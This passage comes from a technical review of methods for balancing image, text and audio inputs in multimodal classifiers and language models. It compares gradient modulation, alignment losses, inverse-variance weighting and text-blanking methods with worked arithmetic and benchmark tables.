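In *See-Saw Modality Balance*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied gradient modulation to classifiers for paired text and images, such as memes and illustrated recipes. Their method, BalGrad, makes separate predictions from the text and the image, each with its own loss, and trains the two predictions to agree.

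The separate losses directly address the undertrained image encoder. The encoder's own classifier and loss depend only on the photograph, so a good caption cannot reduce its error. Modality dropout has the same effect, but only on examples with the caption hidden.

### Training two predictions to agree

BalGrad measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the same answers k, it is

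KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k × ln(p_k / q_k)

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and large when q gives a low probability to an answer that is likely under p. Swapping p and q generally changes the divergence. In the dog example, the text gives "dog" a probability of 0.953 and the photograph gives it 0.550. The divergence is 0.42 when p is the text's prediction and q is the photograph's, and 0.71 when they are swapped.

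BalGrad uses the divergence in both directions. With equal weights, this would pull the better prediction towards the worse one as well as the reverse, so the program sets the weights from the two separate losses:

W_text = L_text / (L_text + L_image)

W_image = L_image / (L_text + L_image)

Here the losses are 0.049 for the text and 0.598 for the photograph, so the weights are 0.075 and 0.925. Kwon and colleagues intend the slower input's prediction to move strongly towards the faster one's, and the faster one's to move only slightly. Their printed formulas appear to do the opposite if the first distribution in each divergence is a fixed target, as is usual when one network learns from another.

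They also multiply the combined KL gradient by a factor that grows with the iteration number t, so that each encoder can first learn on its own:

0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−t))

This factor is 0.75 at the start and already 0.997 at the fifth iteration, so it hardly delays anything.

If text is usually the better predictor, alignment risks training the image encoder to reproduce the text's prediction even on examples where the text is wrong. The separate image loss counteracts this on those examples because it uses the correct label.

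### Projecting a gradient

The alignment can also conflict with the main task. BalGrad compares the gradient of the combined prediction's loss, g_task, with the KL gradient, g_KL. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves the combined prediction increases the disagreement between the inputs. The program then removes the conflicting part:

g_new = g_task − (g_task · g_KL / |g_KL|²) × g_KL

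Suppose the network has just two weights, one in the text layers and one in the image layers, with g_task = (4, 1) and g_KL = (−1, 2). The dot product is −4 + 2 = −2, and the squared length of g_KL is 5. The projection gives

g_new = (4, 1) + 0.4 × (−1, 2) = (3.6, 1.8)

The new gradient is at right angles to g_KL, so a small step along it leaves the disagreement roughly unchanged. The text weight moves slightly less than before, and the image weight moves nearly twice as far. That shift comes from the direction of g_KL in this example, as the projection does not itself favour the weaker input.

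On a set of memes, the two gradients conflicted in 78% of training steps without projection and 32% with it.

### Comparing the methods

Kwon and colleagues used ViT to encode images and BERT to encode text. They froze both pretrained encoders and trained only the layers above them, always on complete image-text pairs. At test time they gave the classifier intact pairs, pairs with one input blank, or pairs with one input corrupted. They corrupted images by covering 30% of the image with black and white specks, and text by deleting 15% of the tokens.

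One of the rival methods was OGM-GE, which slows whichever encoder is ahead. Another was AGM, from Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*. AGM estimates each input's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without that input, so it also works on networks that mix their inputs early. It multiplies an input's training signal by

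k = exp(−α × (r − τ))

where r is the input's current strength relative to the others, τ is a running average of that strength and α sets how strongly the method intervenes. It therefore allows a lasting difference between inputs, whereas OGM-GE aims for equality.

Li and colleagues found that AGM usually pushed models towards the more informative input, which can be the text. On CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment dataset with words and voice, AGM raised the accuracy attributable to text from 73.6% to 79.4%, while the accuracy attributable to voice stayed at 73.1%. On CREMA-D, where the picture was more informative but under-used, AGM strengthened the picture's contribution instead.

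The table gives BalGrad's main results. The scores are accuracy for Food-101, AUROC for Hateful Memes and macro-F1 (the average F1 over all categories) for MM-IMDb, each on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column is the missing-input gap.

| Dataset | Training | Both inputs | Image removed | Text removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | Ordinary | 76.01 | 12.99 | 63.52 | 50.53 |
| | OGM-GE | 77.42 | 13.86 | 61.45 | 47.59 |
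| | AGM | 78.93 | 22.60 | 63.13 | 40.53 |
| | BalGrad | 80.32 | 25.49 | 65.03 | 39.54 |
| Hateful Memes | Ordinary | 65.10 | 64.34 | 55.60 | 8.74 |
| | OGM-GE | 66.70 | 66.83 | 57.20 | 9.63 |
| | AGM | 64.69 | 66.25 | 56.20 | 10.05 |
| | BalGrad | 67.35 | 65.86 | 57.58 | 8.28 |
| MM-IMDb | Ordinary | 44.09 | 18.85 | 18.40 | 0.45 |
| | OGM-GE | 42.22 | 24.48 | 12.31 | 12.17 |
| | AGM | 43.93 | 17.57 | 15.46 | 2.11 |
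| | BalGrad | 43.19 | 18.81 | 17.47 | 1.34 |

### Memes, where text dominates

Hateful Memes is the closest of the three to the problem of text over-reliance. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (*The Hateful Memes Challenge*, 2020) designed it so that neither the text nor the image would be enough on its own. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a replacement picture or text that made it harmless. The words "love the way you smell today" are cruel over a photograph of a skunk and harmless over one of roses, but a classifier that ignores the picture must give both versions the same score.

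BalGrad raised AUROC by 2.25 points on complete memes and by 1.98 points with the text removed, so the classifier had learned more from the images. But AUROC also rose by 1.52 points with the images removed, so the gap between image-only and text-only AUROC narrowed by only 0.46 points.

The drop in performance from removing each input is more informative than the gap. Removing the picture lowered performance by 0.76 points after ordinary training and by 1.49 after BalGrad. The picture's contribution roughly doubled but was still very small for a dataset built to require it. Removing the text lowered performance by 9.50 points after ordinary training and by 9.77 after BalGrad, so by this measure the classifier still depended on the text as much as before.

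Even these modest gains are uncertain, because the test set had only 500 memes. If half were hateful, as in the original evaluation sets, the standard error of an AUROC near 66 is about 2.4 points. Comparing two classifiers on the same memes is more precise, but differences of half a point still mean little. Kiela and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 65.05 for a text-only BERT classifier, on what is probably the same 500-meme set. The ordinary two-input classifier did no better, and BalGrad did about two points better. Visual BERT, which mixes image and text throughout the network, reached 74.14.

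When inputs were corrupted rather than removed, the image seemed to matter more than the text. After ordinary training, the classifier scored 63.64 with a noisy image and 65.09 with damaged text. It did even worse with a noisy image than with no image, as Kang and colleagues found for multimodal language models. BalGrad reduced the gap between the noisy-image and damaged-text scores from 1.45 points to 0.18, but losing 15% of a short caption's tokens is a much milder test than losing the whole caption.

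The effect was clearer on Memotion, a second meme dataset where text dominates. The F1 score rose from 49.29 to 52.78 with the text removed, and from 58.34 to 59.48 with the image removed. The gap between these two scores fell from 9.05 points to 6.70, although the paper lists half of each figure. With both inputs, the score was almost unchanged, rising from 70.55 to 70.77.

### When an extra input hurts

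After training with OGM-GE or AGM, the Hateful Memes classifier scored higher with the image removed than with both inputs. Kwon and colleagues call this negative transfer, meaning the additional input makes the model worse. The difference was 1.56 points for AGM. For OGM-GE it was 0.13 points, which is far too small to interpret on 500 memes.

Negative transfer has a stricter meaning in research on transfer learning, where a model learns one task with the help of data from another. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) say in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* that it occurs when the same training algorithm gives a higher expected error with the extra data than without it. The equivalent test for memes would compare a classifier trained on text alone with one trained on text and images. Kwon and colleagues trained on both and removed the image only at test time. A classifier can fail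 their test because it combines its inputs badly, even if training with images improved its reading of the text.

With BalGrad, the classifier did not do better without the image than with it, and the gap narrowed. The ablations suggest that achieving both results required both parts of the method. With weighted alignment alone, the classifier scored 66.37 without the image and 65.80 with it. Projection alone avoided this problem, but each part used alone widened the gap, to 9.34 and 9.20 points.

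### The dominant input depends on the encoders

BalGrad's largest gain came on Food-101, which pairs photographs of 101 dishes with recipe text. The ordinary classifier depended heavily on the photograph, so balancing meant making more use of the text. BalGrad raised accuracy from 13.0 to 25.5% with the photograph removed, and by 4.3 points with both inputs. AGM achieved much of the same improvement.

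The photograph dominated only because of how Kwon and colleagues trained the classifier. *Supervised Multimodal Bitransformers for Classifying Images and Text* (Kiela, Bhooshan and colleagues, 2019) fine-tuned the encoders instead of freezing them. BERT then reached 87.2% accuracy on Food-101 from the text alone, compared with 63.2% for an image network. That was almost seven points higher than BalGrad with both inputs. In *Batch Augmentation with Unimodal Fine-tuning for Multimodal Learning* (2025), even a small network using only the recipe titles reached 83.4%.

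Kwon and colleagues froze the encoders to save computation and to ensure that any gain came from their method. That is a sensible control, but it also means that no balancing method could make up for what the frozen BERT failed to extract. Fine-tuning the encoders made a far larger difference than balancing did. In *UniS-MMC*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2023) reached 93.7% by fine-tuning ViT and BERT and joining their features. Adding a loss for each input and aligning the features raised this to 94.7%.

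In MM-IMDb, where the task is to assign genres to a film from its poster and plot summary, neither input seemed to dominate. The ordinary classifier scored about the same whichever one was removed. BalGrad lowered the score with both inputs by 0.90 points and widened the gap between the two single-input scores by 0.89. These losses are small, but there was no imbalance to correct. OGM-GE did more harm, widening the gap to 12.17 points by making the classifier depend more on the plot summary.

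The ordinary classifier was almost perfectly balanced but not robust, as its score fell from 44 to about 18 whichever input Kwon and colleagues removed. The balance was also specific to these encoders, since in the 2019 experiments fine-tuned BERT scored 59.9 from the plot alone and the image network scored 32.5 from the poster. When Kwon and colleagues replaced their encoders with ResNet and DistilBERT, conventional training made the model rely heavily on text. BalGrad had the smallest gap in that comparison and in tests with BLIP, a model that generates text.

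### A text shortcut in medical diagnosis

Doctors' notes can make the answer even easier to find than captions do, because they often state or strongly imply the diagnosis. *UniMod* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in InternVL2.5-8B, a multimodal language model, using two tasks, each with 7,000 training cases and 2,000 test cases. One was to detect glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye and clinical notes. The other was to detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays and radiology reports in the CheXpert Plus dataset.

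The original text contained too many clues to the diagnosis. The word "glaucoma" appeared in 98.6% of the eye patients' notes, and 97% of the radiologists' summaries mentioned an effusion, the medical term for the fluid. Gu and colleagues therefore removed diagnostic terms, drug names and procedures from the notes, and deleted report sentences that mentioned the fluid. Text was still the better predictor. A model trained only on the notes reached an AUC of 0.814 (the same measure as AUROC, here from 0 to 1), compared with 0.734 for one trained only on the eye photographs.

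They then fine-tuned the model on both inputs with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to a frozen network. The combined model reached only 0.716, worse than either separately trained model. This result comes much closer to the strict definition of negative transfer than the meme result does, because the models with and without the additional input were trained separately.

At the end of training, the loss was 0.026 for predictions from the text and image together and 0.774 for predictions from the image alone. These losses correspond to an average confidence in the right answer of roughly 97% and 46%, respectively. Gu and colleagues conclude that the model met its training objective through the text, so the image encoder never had to learn to diagnose.

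The image loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because standard training never includes image-only predictions, and a model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.693. The shortcut also can't be the whole explanation, because the jointly trained model scored only 0.703 with the image removed, compared with 0.814 for the model trained only on text. Joint training had evidently harmed the model's use of the notes too. The very low training loss and poor test score suggest overfitting.

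### Separate diagnoses and two kinds of alignment

UniMod, like BalGrad, trains an image-only, a text-only and a combined prediction. In a language model, text tokens normally attend to the image tokens that precede them, so a "text-only" prediction could contain information from the image. To prevent this, UniMod blocks attention between the two inputs and lets only the final prediction token attend to both.

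Cross-modal alignment brings the model's representations of a patient's image and notes closer together. The program averages the internal vectors of the image tokens, does the same for the text tokens, and penalises the squared distance between the two averages. A subtle change in the optic nerve that the notes describe can then influence what the image encoder learns.

Alignment within a modality works on different patients. A contrastive loss pulls together the image vectors of patients with the same diagnosis and pushes apart those of patients with different diagnoses, and a matching loss does this for the text vectors. The complete objective is

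L = L_image + L_text + L_both + λ₂ × L_across + λ₃ × L_within

The program adjusts λ₂ and λ₃ during training according to the size of each loss's gradient.

| Training, glaucoma | Both inputs | Image removed | Text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | – | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Standard LoRA | 0.716 | 0.703 | 0.627 |
| UniMod | 0.850 | 0.813 | 0.736 |

UniMod restored performance on each input alone to the level of a separately trained model, and performed better still with both inputs. The missing-input gap barely changed, from 0.076 to 0.077, because both single-input scores rose by about 0.11. The standard LoRA figures are uncertain, however, because the paper elsewhere gives 0.685 with the image removed and 0.662 with the text removed.

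On chest X-rays, the gap between the AUC from the report alone and the AUC from the X-ray alone fell from 0.58 to 0.06. The standard model scored 0.91 from the report and 0.33 from the X-ray. Gu and colleagues treat this difference as the size of the text shortcut, but part of it may arise because the model was not used to missing reports. A model that had learned nothing from X-rays should score about 0.5, and a score of 0.33 means that the model tended to rank healthy patients above sick ones.

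With both inputs, UniMod reached 0.966 on this task, compared with 0.961 for the model trained on reports alone, so the X-ray added little. OGM-GE and gradient blending did worse than the text-only model, at 0.918 and 0.919. Gu and colleagues argue that such methods fail because they never require the weaker input to predict the diagnosis. Their own results on glaucoma are less clear-cut, because in one comparison the full method had an AUC of 0.857, while a version that kept the alignment losses but replaced the separate predictions with gradient modulation had an AUC of 0.849.

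Gu and colleagues caution that removing an input shows whether a decision depends on it, but not which cues within it are spurious. A model that needs the notes might use a relevant symptom or a doctor's habitual phrasing, and removing the notes would lower its score in either case.

A model with better single-input scores may still ignore the scan when it also has the notes. In a test of the attention block, UniMod's separate text prediction reached 0.855 on glaucoma, about the same as its combined prediction. The image encoder had learned to diagnose, but it may have added almost nothing to the final answer. Gu and colleagues did show two selected cases in which the text was inconclusive and UniMod was right while the standard model was wrong. In the glaucoma case, UniMod gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.566. Neither they nor Kwon and colleagues tested cases in which the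 text clearly points to the wrong answer and the image to the right one.

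## Experiments against equal balance: a stronger audio signal and a captioning model

OGM-GE slows whichever encoder is ahead, so its implicit target is equal progress. BalGrad pushes the predictions made from each input separately to agree. Neither method estimates how much each input should count. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether equal balance is a good target, and in some of their experiments it was not.

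### Speeding up the input that is already ahead

Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, first experimented on the emotion clips in CREMA-D. In ordinary joint training, the audio branch of their network was more accurate than the visual branch. When they multiplied the audio encoder's gradient by five, the whole network became more accurate. It should have become less accurate if the leading input holds the other one back, as Peng and colleagues argued.

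This result is only weak evidence against the theory. The experiment used plain gradient descent, so multiplying an encoder's gradient by five was equivalent to multiplying its learning rate by five. Both encoders may have been learning too slowly. Ruling this out would also require speeding up the picture encoder alone, and then both encoders together, but the paper's main text reports no such runs.

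Whether sound was the stronger input is also debatable. A network trained on the picture alone scored 62.2% and one trained on the sound alone scored 57.3%, while the joint network scored 58.8%. Sound was stronger only inside the joint network, as it had been in the PMR experiments.

### The inverse-variance rule

The theoretical case against equality treats the network's output as a weighted average of two single-input predictions:

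f = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The expected squared error of f has three parts: the squared bias (systematic error), the variance (scatter) and noise that no model can remove. If the two predictions have uncorrelated errors, with variances v₁ and v₂, then

Var(f) = w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂

Replacing w₂ with 1 − w₁ and setting the slope to zero gives

2w₁v₁ − 2(1 − w₁)v₂ = 0, so w₁ = v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

Each weight is therefore inversely proportional to that input's variance, as it is for the ideal observer in perception research.

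Suppose the variances are 1 and 4. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8. Equal weights give 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from ignoring the noisier input. Equal weights are best only when the variances are equal.

Real inputs often have correlated errors. An actor who plays anger unconvincingly, for example, may mislead through both voice and face. If the covariance of the errors is c, the variance gains a term 2w₁w₂c and the best weight becomes

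w₁ = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 makes c equal to 1 and w₁ equal to 1, so the noisier input should get no weight. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 would then give a variance of 1.12. Dropping the assumption of uncorrelated errors therefore changes the exact weights but does not make equal weights best. Positive correlation moves the best weights further from equal.

Wei and colleagues also argue that no pair of positive weights can cancel the two biases, so training must reduce each bias separately. Their argument holds only if both predictions err in the same direction, but reducing each bias is sensible either way.

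A bigger difficulty is that the derivation assumes two already trained predictors with fixed variances. It gives the weight each should have in the answer, not how fast each should learn. An encoder may have high variance because it is undertrained, and training it less for that reason could keep it undertrained.

### Turning the rule into a training method

Asymmetric Representation Learning (ARL) nevertheless applies the rule to gradients. At each step, the program sets one input's features to zero to obtain a prediction from the other alone. It cannot observe the variance of that prediction directly, so it substitutes the entropy:

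H = −Σ_k p_k × ln p_k

Entropy is zero when the prediction is certain and largest when all answers are equally likely. The program then computes two ratios. The target ratio is q = H₂/H₁, which is above 1 when input 1 is the more confident. The actual ratio, d, divides the probability that input 1 gives to the correct class by the probability that input 2 gives to it. OGM-GE uses nearly the same ratio, but tries to bring it to 1. ARL computes

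[a₁, a₂] = softmax(T × q, T × d)

and multiplies the two encoders' gradients by 1 + a₁ and 1 + a₂. The constant T, set to 4 or 8, controls how sharply the method reacts.

In the dog classifier, the caption gives "dog" a probability of 0.953 and the photograph gives it 0.550, so d, the ratio of the two, is 1.73. The entropies are 0.191 for text and 0.688 for the image, so q, the ratio of image entropy to text entropy, is 3.6. Because d is less than q, the text is not dominant enough by ARL's standard. With T at 4, ARL almost doubles the text encoder's gradient and leaves the image encoder's nearly unchanged, whereas the 2022 version of OGM-GE would cut the text gradient to 30% of its original size.

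Entropy measures confidence, not reliability. A misleading caption with a logit of −3 has the same entropy of 0.191, so it would produce the same target. A text encoder that has learned to make confident predictions from the wording could therefore receive a larger share than an image encoder with less confident predictions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate based on a single prediction may be imperfect.

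ARL has a safeguard against starving the weaker encoder, because it adds a separate loss for each input:

L = L_joint + 4 × (L₁ + L₂)

As in BalGrad, the separate losses keep training the weaker encoder, even when its joint gradient gets no boost.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | AVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 57.3 | 48.7 | 62.2 |
| Picture only | 62.2 | 52.4 | 31.4 |
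| Joint, ordinary | 58.8 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
| Gradient blending | 68.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| OGM-GE | 64.3 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| AGM | 67.2 | 65.6 | 64.5 |
| PMR | 65.1 | 65.0 | 63.6 |
| ARL | 76.6 | 74.3 | 72.9 |

AVE provides the best evidence against equal balance. Sound alone was twice as accurate as the picture alone, and the balancing methods OGM-GE, AGM and PMR all scored below ordinary training. ARL scored 6.7 points above ordinary training, and its network came to depend on sound about three times as much as on the picture. *PDMP* (2026) also finds that balancing lowers accuracy on AVE, and identifies insufficient training of the better-performing input as the main bottleneck. On CREMA-D, though, the same three balancing methods gained between 5.5 and 8.4 points.

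How much of ARL's gain comes from the inverse-variance target is less clear. On CREMA-D, adding only the separate losses raised accuracy from 58.8% to 67.2%, and adding only the asymmetric factors raised it to 70.2%. Together they raised it to 74.5%. Adding the original gradient back, which changed the factors from a to 1 + a, raised accuracy further to 76.6%. But this change also triples the average factor, so faster learning could explain the improvement. The ablation did not include the more direct test of changing only the target ratio to 1 and keeping the rest of ARL the same.

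Shen, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *AIM*, offer another explanation for why balancing can do harm. In their tests on Kinetics-Sounds, OGM-GE, PMR and a third method raised the picture branch's accuracy from 30.4% to 33.1–34.6%, but lowered the sound branch's from 58.6% to 55.8–57.8%. They suggest that slowing a whole encoder also slows its undertrained layers. Their own method, which gives extra training to the undertrained weights within each encoder, raised the picture branch to 37.3% and the sound branch to 63.2%, so it is possible to help the weaker input without harming the stronger one.

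### Equal gradients in a captioning model

Naseer, Azhar and Mahapatra (2026), in *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains*, tested equality more literally. BLIP captions images using a visual encoder and a language decoder. The researchers fine-tuned it on underwater photographs, aerial photographs and medical scans, under nine training conditions with three random seeds each, for 81 runs in total. Their main score was BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human-written ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

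The decoder has almost twice as many weights as the visual encoder, so the researchers compared the root mean square (RMS) gradient per weight. At the start of training, the language gradient's RMS was four to nine times the visual gradient's. In one condition, they set both RMS values to their geometric mean at every step, so values of 4 and 1 would both become 2.

The table gives BLEU-4 for the five conditions that trained the whole model. The other four trained only part of it.

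| Training | Underwater | Aerial | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.2420 | 0.4463 | 0.0215 |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 0.2838 | 0.4788 | 0.0238 |
| Two-phase learning rate | 0.2775 | 0.4789 | 0.0244 |
| Two-phase, decoder frozen at first | 0.2920 | 0.4695 | 0.0221 |
| Learning rate 0.00001, equal gradients | 0.3041 | 0.4681 | 0.0241 |

Compared with the same learning rate without rescaling, equal gradients raised the underwater score by 0.0203, lowered the aerial score by 0.0107 and made almost no difference on medical scans. Naseer and colleagues call the aerial result the worst among full fine-tuning methods, but the run with the higher learning rate scored lower, at 0.4463. Equal gradients came last among the other four methods, and the difference from the frozen-decoder condition was well within the variation between seeds.

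The aerial result is also weaker evidence against balance than it appears. Even without rescaling, the run at the lower learning rate ended with the two gradients within about 2% of each other per weight, so two runs that were both close to balance got different scores. This supports Naseer and colleagues' conclusion that how a model reaches balance matters, but it is not evidence that ending in balance is bad. In the underwater runs, where forcing equality helped most, the language gradient had remained about 1.3 times as large as the visual one without rescaling. Forcing equality may therefore help more when the gradients would otherwise be unequal, but there are only three datasets.

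Lowering the learning rate was a simpler remedy. On underwater photographs, it removed most of the imbalance and raised the score by 0.0418, twice as much as equalizing the gradients then added.

Naseer and colleagues also found that a configuration error can cause a visual encoder to be neglected. They had applied LoRA with a commonly reused setting that selects layers by name. In BLIP, those names occur only in the decoder, so the visual encoder received no trainable weights, and no warning appeared. Adding the correct names raised BLEU-4 on all three datasets, including an increase from 0.1813 to 0.1973 on underwater photographs.

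The study provides little direct evidence about text over-reliance. A model's captions can score better on BLEU-4 because its decoder has learned the usual phrasing of underwater captions, even if the model uses the picture no more than before. Naseer and colleagues ran no tests with missing or conflicting inputs. They also tested only fixed rules, not adaptive methods such as OGM-GE and BalGrad, and used one fairly small model.

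### What AdamW does to a rescaled gradient

The BLIP experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly in a separate operation. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square. With the usual settings,

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

step = learning rate × m / √v

leaving out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a method multiplies every gradient by k from the start, both m and √v grow by a factor of k and the step stays the same. A steady gradient of 4 gives 4/√16 = 1, and a steady gradient of 2 gives 2/√4 = 1.

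When k changes partway through training, Adam cancels the change only slowly, because v averages over many past updates. If a method permanently halves a steady gradient, for example, the step is 52% of its former size after 100 updates, 69% after 1,000 and 93% after 3,000. Factors that change during training therefore affect the weights, but less than their size suggests. This fits the weakened boost that Vo and colleagues measured on CMU-MOSI.

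The same arithmetic makes the captioning result harder to interpret. Forcing equality enlarged BLIP's visual gradients two- to threefold at first but hardly at all by the end. AdamW would cancel the early enlargement. Later, v would still contain those enlarged gradients, making the visual steps smaller and the language steps larger than they would have been without rescaling. Equal gradients may therefore have shifted later updates towards language, and it remains unclear what produced the underwater gain.

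Adam may also help explain some disappointing results on data where text is the strongest modality. Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, compared several balancing methods under Adam, with the learning rate tuned for each. On words and video from CMU-MOSI, ordinary joint training scored 74.4%, OGM-GE 73.5%, AGM 74.6% and PMR 75.5%. Training each encoder separately before joining them scored 75.7%, higher than any balancing method.

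Cancellation by Adam can't fully explain the lack of improvement. ReconBoost, which trains the inputs in turn, is the only method that Kaffeza and colleagues report under both optimisers. With plain gradient descent and all three inputs, it scored 73.1% on CMU-MOSI, against 73.2% for ordinary training. Kaffeza and colleagues argue that balancing methods measure how quickly an input fits the training data, when they should measure how much it helps on new data. When the researchers computed the balancing ratios on a small set of held-out examples, the ratios became steadier, but accuracy did not improve consistently.

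Methods that change the learning rate itself avoid the cancellation, because the optimiser applies the learning rate after dividing by √v.

### How balance, accuracy and compute relate

In *BalanceBenchmark*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran 17 balancing methods on seven datasets using a shared codebase. They measured imbalance as the difference between the inputs' Shapley values.

Nearly all the methods beat ordinary joint training, but the gains varied widely. The best method raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 65.5 to 80.0%, and on the text-and-image dataset Food-101 from 91.7 to 93.2%. Five methods came first on at least one dataset, and MMPareto led on three.

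Xu and colleagues varied the strength of AGM and gradient blending on CREMA-D to see how balance affects accuracy. As imbalance fell from a high level, accuracy rose, then levelled off. When they balanced the inputs further, accuracy fell, in some cases below that of ordinary training. They call the most accurate setting "relative balance" and the most equal one "absolute balance". They attribute the difference between the two to inputs that carry unequal amounts of information, though they show the curves for only these two methods on one dataset.

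Their results on CMU-MOSEI, where text dominates, fit this explanation. A network trained only on text scored 80.6%, while ordinary training with text, sound and video scored 79.0%. Only three of the 16 balancing methods they tested there beat text alone, and the best reached 81.2%. Sound alone and video alone each scored about 71%, with an F1 score close to that of a network that always gives the more common answer. It would make little sense to force text into equal balance with inputs this weak, at least with these encoders.

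A comparison by Vo and colleagues on CREMA-D gives more support to balance. The encoder columns in the table show each encoder's probe accuracy after training with each method. InfoReg regularises the training of each encoder.

| Training | Sound encoder (%) | Picture encoder (%) | Gap | Whole network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGM-GE and boost | 57.9 | 55.5 | 2.3 | 71.5 |
| InfoReg | 60.8 | 58.0 | 2.9 | 67.7 |
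| OGM-GE | 58.0 | 51.7 | 6.4 | 69.1 |
| MMPareto | 60.0 | 52.6 | 7.4 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary | 58.7 | 46.1 | 12.5 | 61.6 |
| Boost | 57.3 | 44.6 | 12.7 | 62.7 |
| Gradient blending | 57.8 | 37.0 | 20.7 | 61.1 |
| AGM | 55.3 | 17.7 | 37.6 | 57.4 |

Ranking the methods by gap gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. So when an input is badly undertrained, methods that narrow the gap also tend to improve the network. AGM's picture encoder, for instance, was barely better than chance, although this may partly reflect differences from its original set-up. However, InfoReg produced better sound and picture features than OGM-GE with the boost, but its whole network was 3.7 points less accurate, so good encoders are not enough if the network combines their features poorly.

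Xu and colleagues found no method that was consistently accurate and also needed little computation. On average, methods that change how the network processes or fuses features needed the least, at 6.9 × 10¹³ operations. Methods that change the loss needed 8.4 × 10¹³, those that resample the data needed 11.4 × 10¹³, and those that change the optimisation needed 16.9 × 10¹³. Computation varies widely within the last group, which includes gradient modulation, a method that adds very little in its simplest form.

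### Comparing each input with its own progress

In *Balancing Multimodal Learning via Functional Progress* (October 2026), Gu, Wan and colleagues object to any comparison of confidence or gradient size across modalities. Sound and pictures naturally differ in both, so a gap between their scores doesn't necessarily mean that one is undertrained. This objection applies to both ARL's use of entropy and OGM-GE's ratio.

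Their method, FGMO, first trains a separate network on each modality and records how much a typical update changes that network's output. During joint training, it measures the same quantity for each encoder and divides it by the value recorded when that modality's separate network had a similar loss. The ratio, ρ, is low when an encoder changes the output less than it would if trained alone.

Every 20 steps, the program reallocates the total change in output among the inputs. It multiplies each input's share s by ρ^(−λ), then rescales the shares to sum to 1. If sound and picture each have a share of 0.5, and ρ is 1.2 for sound and 0.6 for the picture, the default λ of 1 gives new shares of one-third for sound and two-thirds for the picture. The program achieves these shares by changing the learning rates, and Adam does not cancel those changes.

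To test the signal, Gu and colleagues saved 1,000 checkpoints from ordinary training runs on six datasets. They resumed training from each one with and without an intervention guided by ρ, and the intervention improved accuracy in 83.7% of cases. On CREMA-D, two older signals gave useful guidance early in training, but later they still showed a large gap between sound and picture, and acting on it reduced accuracy. A method that keeps correcting a natural difference between the inputs can therefore help early in training and do harm later.

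The table gives their main accuracy results in per cent. OGM comes from the same paper as OGM-GE. AUG adjusts training according to how well the model can classify from each input. The Twitter and Sarcasm datasets pair text with images.

| Training | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | VGGSound | Twitter | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single input | 63.2 | 55.6 | 46.6 | 73.7 | 81.4 |
| Joint, ordinary | 63.6 | 64.6 | 51.2 | 70.1 | 82.9 |
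| OGM | 66.1 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 70.6 | 83.6 |
| AGM | 67.3 | 67.9 | 47.1 | 72.6 | 83.1 |
| ARL | 83.8 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 73.9 | – |
| AUG | 85.2 | 72.6 | 53.0 | 75.1 | 85.1 |
| FGMO | 85.9 | 75.7 | 53.4 | 76.3 | 85.5 |

FGMO came first on all five datasets, and on a sixth with three kinds of video input, but on most of them it led the next-best method by less than a point. The experimental set-up also affects scores considerably, since ARL scored seven points higher on CREMA-D in these experiments than in its own paper. FGMO takes longer to train than the reported times indicate, because it needs the separate networks to be trained first, and Gu and colleagues exclude that stage from their comparison.

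On Twitter, where text is the stronger input, adding images through ordinary training lowered accuracy by 3.6 points compared with text alone. OGM and AGM recovered only part of that loss, while FGMO scored 2.6 points above text alone.

Gu and colleagues also report each branch's accuracy on Sarcasm, where FGMO raised the image branch from 69.1 to 71.7% and the text branch from 80.7 to 82.8%. The gap between them shrank by only 0.4 points, so nearly all of the benefit came from training both branches better.

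## Changing the training text: blanked words and misleading descriptions

A classifier can still learn from its label when its caption is dropped for a training step. A multimodal language model is trained on one sequence of tokens, usually the image, then the question, then the answer, and it learns to predict each answer token from everything before it. Its text cannot all be dropped, because that would remove both the question, which specifies what to look for in the image, and the answer, which is the target needed to compute the loss.

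The model also receives the words of the answer as input. After the model makes its prediction for "red" in "a dog catching a red frisbee", the program supplies "red" as context for the next prediction. Ordinary prose is so predictable that a model can often guess the next word with little help from the picture.

Researchers have therefore changed the training text in more limited ways. BlankTokens blanks out some of the input words. Selection by visual information gain keeps the text intact but trains mainly on words that the picture makes easier to predict. A third approach adds descriptions, some of them false, to the questions.

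### Blanking some of the words

*Perceiving Beyond Language Priors* (Ghatkesar and Venkatesh, 2025) introduced BlankTokens, a method that replaces the first five text tokens of each training input, and about 20% of the later ones at random, with a reserved token that has no meaning. The targets stay the same. If the method also blanks the second "a" in the caption "A brown dog on the beach is catching a red frisbee", the model must predict "frisbee" from the picture and the words "beach", "is", "catching" and "red".

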